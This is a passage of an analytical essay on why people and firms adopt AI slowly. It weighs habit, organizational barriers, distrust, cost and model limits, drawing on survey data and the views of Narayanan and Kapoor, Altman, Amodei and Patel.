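Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a much longer wait, with the large economic effects taking decades. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of applications, and adoption. They argue that each moves at its own speed, and that adoption is limited by how fast people, organizations and institutions can change.

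In these terms, Altman's iPhone story is about developing applications and his Blockbuster story is about adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor particularly emphasize safety. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signs it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for warning the doctor. If a hospital takes a year to test such a tool before relying on it, the delay is a reasonable precaution rather than stubbornness.

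Firms that have adopted AI have mostly not reorganized around it, and many use it in only part of their work. According to the NC Department of Commerce, 63% of businesses in the state that use AI made no operational changes to support it, while 16% developed new workflows and 16% trained their staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of American firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

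McElheran, a researcher who studies how firms adopt technology, holds a similar view, according to MIT Sloan. She thinks inertia and adjustment costs may be the biggest barriers to AI, as they were for word processors and even double-entry bookkeeping. She also thinks these barriers exist for good reasons. When a firm changes one part of a system, the other parts have to keep up or things "come unglued."

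Organizational barriers are hard to distinguish from habit. An outsider might use the term "organizational barriers" both for a bank's review of an AI agent's access to customer accounts, which has a reason, and for a monthly report that nobody reads and that staff compile by hand only because they always have. Gallup's data don't separate the two either. Among workers who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI, 78% used it frequently, compared with 44% of other workers, but managers who hold back may do so out of caution or habit.

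Barriers within organizations also can't explain why people don't use free chatbots at home, where they need no one's approval. A forecast of decades looks too long for some kinds of work, given how quickly employees at the AI companies have changed the way they work. But those companies had every reason to make the change easy, so a hospital or a bank could well take far longer.

### Distrust

Americans' use of chatbots has kept rising even though many remain skeptical of AI. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which only 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. In the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, according to The Next Web (2026).

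Because 49% use chatbots and 16% expect AI to benefit society, at least two-thirds of users do not expect it to. A low opinion of AI's effects evidently does not stop people from trying it.

ING's *AI monthly* says that in Europe, the young and the more educated use generative AI most and also worry most about losing their jobs to it.

But distrust may affect how much people rely on AI more than whether they try it. Many people would ask a chatbot how long to boil an egg, which requires hardly any trust, but would refuse to let an agent answer their email. To allow that, they would have to believe that the agent will keep private messages private, won't promise a client something impossible, and won't delete the wrong thing.

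Gallup's figures are consistent with this. Privacy, security and compliance concerns were almost as common among infrequent users (38%) as among non-users (43%). Ethical opposition was much less common among infrequent users, at 25% against 43%. Ethical objections seem to keep some people from starting to use AI, while worries about data seem to continue after people start and may keep their use light. A stronger test would be to ask the same people what they have delegated and check whether those who trust the company more delegate more.

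Distrust is also partly a response to the other obstacles. The 45% of Pew's non-users who give doubts about accuracy as a major reason are judging, rightly or wrongly, what models can do. Some may be basing that judgment on a chatbot they tried in 2023. If so, they still believe in a fault that the technology no longer has, and better models will not change their minds until something persuades them to look again.

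### Cost

Few non-users cite cost. It was a reason for 7% of the North Carolina firms without plans to use AI, and Euronews gives 5.7% for medium-sized EU businesses. Since chatbots have free versions, price should not keep many people from trying one. In *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, income predicted whether people used AI, but among users it had little to do with how many things they used it for. Income may predict use because people with higher incomes more often have desk jobs.

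Surveys of non-users probably understate how much cost limits heavy use of agents. Patel cites an OpenAI report that the heaviest 10% of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the beginning of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. Hardly any other employer would pay that much for an ordinary employee, but firms that have never considered using AI this way would not list cost as a reason.

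### How to tell them apart

Each explanation implies that a particular change would increase use, and each would be in trouble if certain results turned up.

| Explanation | A change that should increase use | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A break in routine, such as a new job | People starting new jobs use AI no more than similar people who stay put |
| Product design | A new interface for the same model | Only better models increase use |
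| Missing abilities | A better model in the same product | Similar people with the same model and tasks use it very differently |
| Organization | Faster approval, or a redesign of shared work | People who work alone use AI no more deeply than those in large firms |
| Distrust | Enforceable guarantees about data and mistakes | People who trust AI delegate no more than those who don't |
| Cost | Free access to the most powerful agents | Free access leaves use unchanged |

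The ONS found that among British firms using AI, the smallest were almost twice as likely as the largest to use it extensively, which favors the organizational explanation. The wide differences in use among people with the same models suggest that the models' missing abilities are not the only cause, though researchers have rarely been able to compare people with the same tasks. Nobody has yet tested the habit explanation, which would require comparing people who changed jobs with similar people who stayed in theirs.

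Several obstacles can also operate at once, which makes each look less important than it is. Suppose people will let an agent handle their email only if five conditions hold: the agent is good enough, they trust it, their employer allows it, they know how to set it up, and they get around to changing their routine. If each condition holds for 80% of people, independently of the others, all five hold for 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An experiment that removed one obstacle for everybody would raise use only to 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The researchers might conclude that this obstacle was minor, but removing any of the other four instead would give the same result.

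If the other four obstacles were already gone, removing the last would raise use from 80% to 100%, a gain of 20 points instead of 8. The importance of habit therefore depends on which other obstacles remain, so we can't attribute a fixed percentage of the delay to it. Real obstacles also overlap, since someone who thinks an agent makes mistakes is unlikely to learn how to set one up. This may be one reason why telling Danish workers how much time ChatGPT would save had so little effect on how many used it.

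Most of these explanations can be true together. Amodei's approval delays, Narayanan and Kapoor's cautious institutions and the routines Altman describes could all slow the same company. But Altman's statement that all the technological pieces are in place contradicts Patel's claim that models lack the learning abilities most jobs require. For whole jobs, Epoch's trial supports Patel's claim. Amodei agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that organizations take time, but he expects a few years where they expect decades.

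Habit is most likely to be the main cause where other obstacles are weakest, as in small, low-risk chores that AI already does well for people who have it and are allowed to use it. Copying text between messaging apps, one of Altman's examples, is probably such a chore. For an entire job, other explanations are more likely.

That could change as models improve. If Patel's new forecast is right and AI matches the best human experts by 2030, missing abilities will no longer explain slow adoption. His hiring argument implies that companies should then take on AI workers extremely quickly. If they don't, the remaining explanations are trust, cost, organization and habit.
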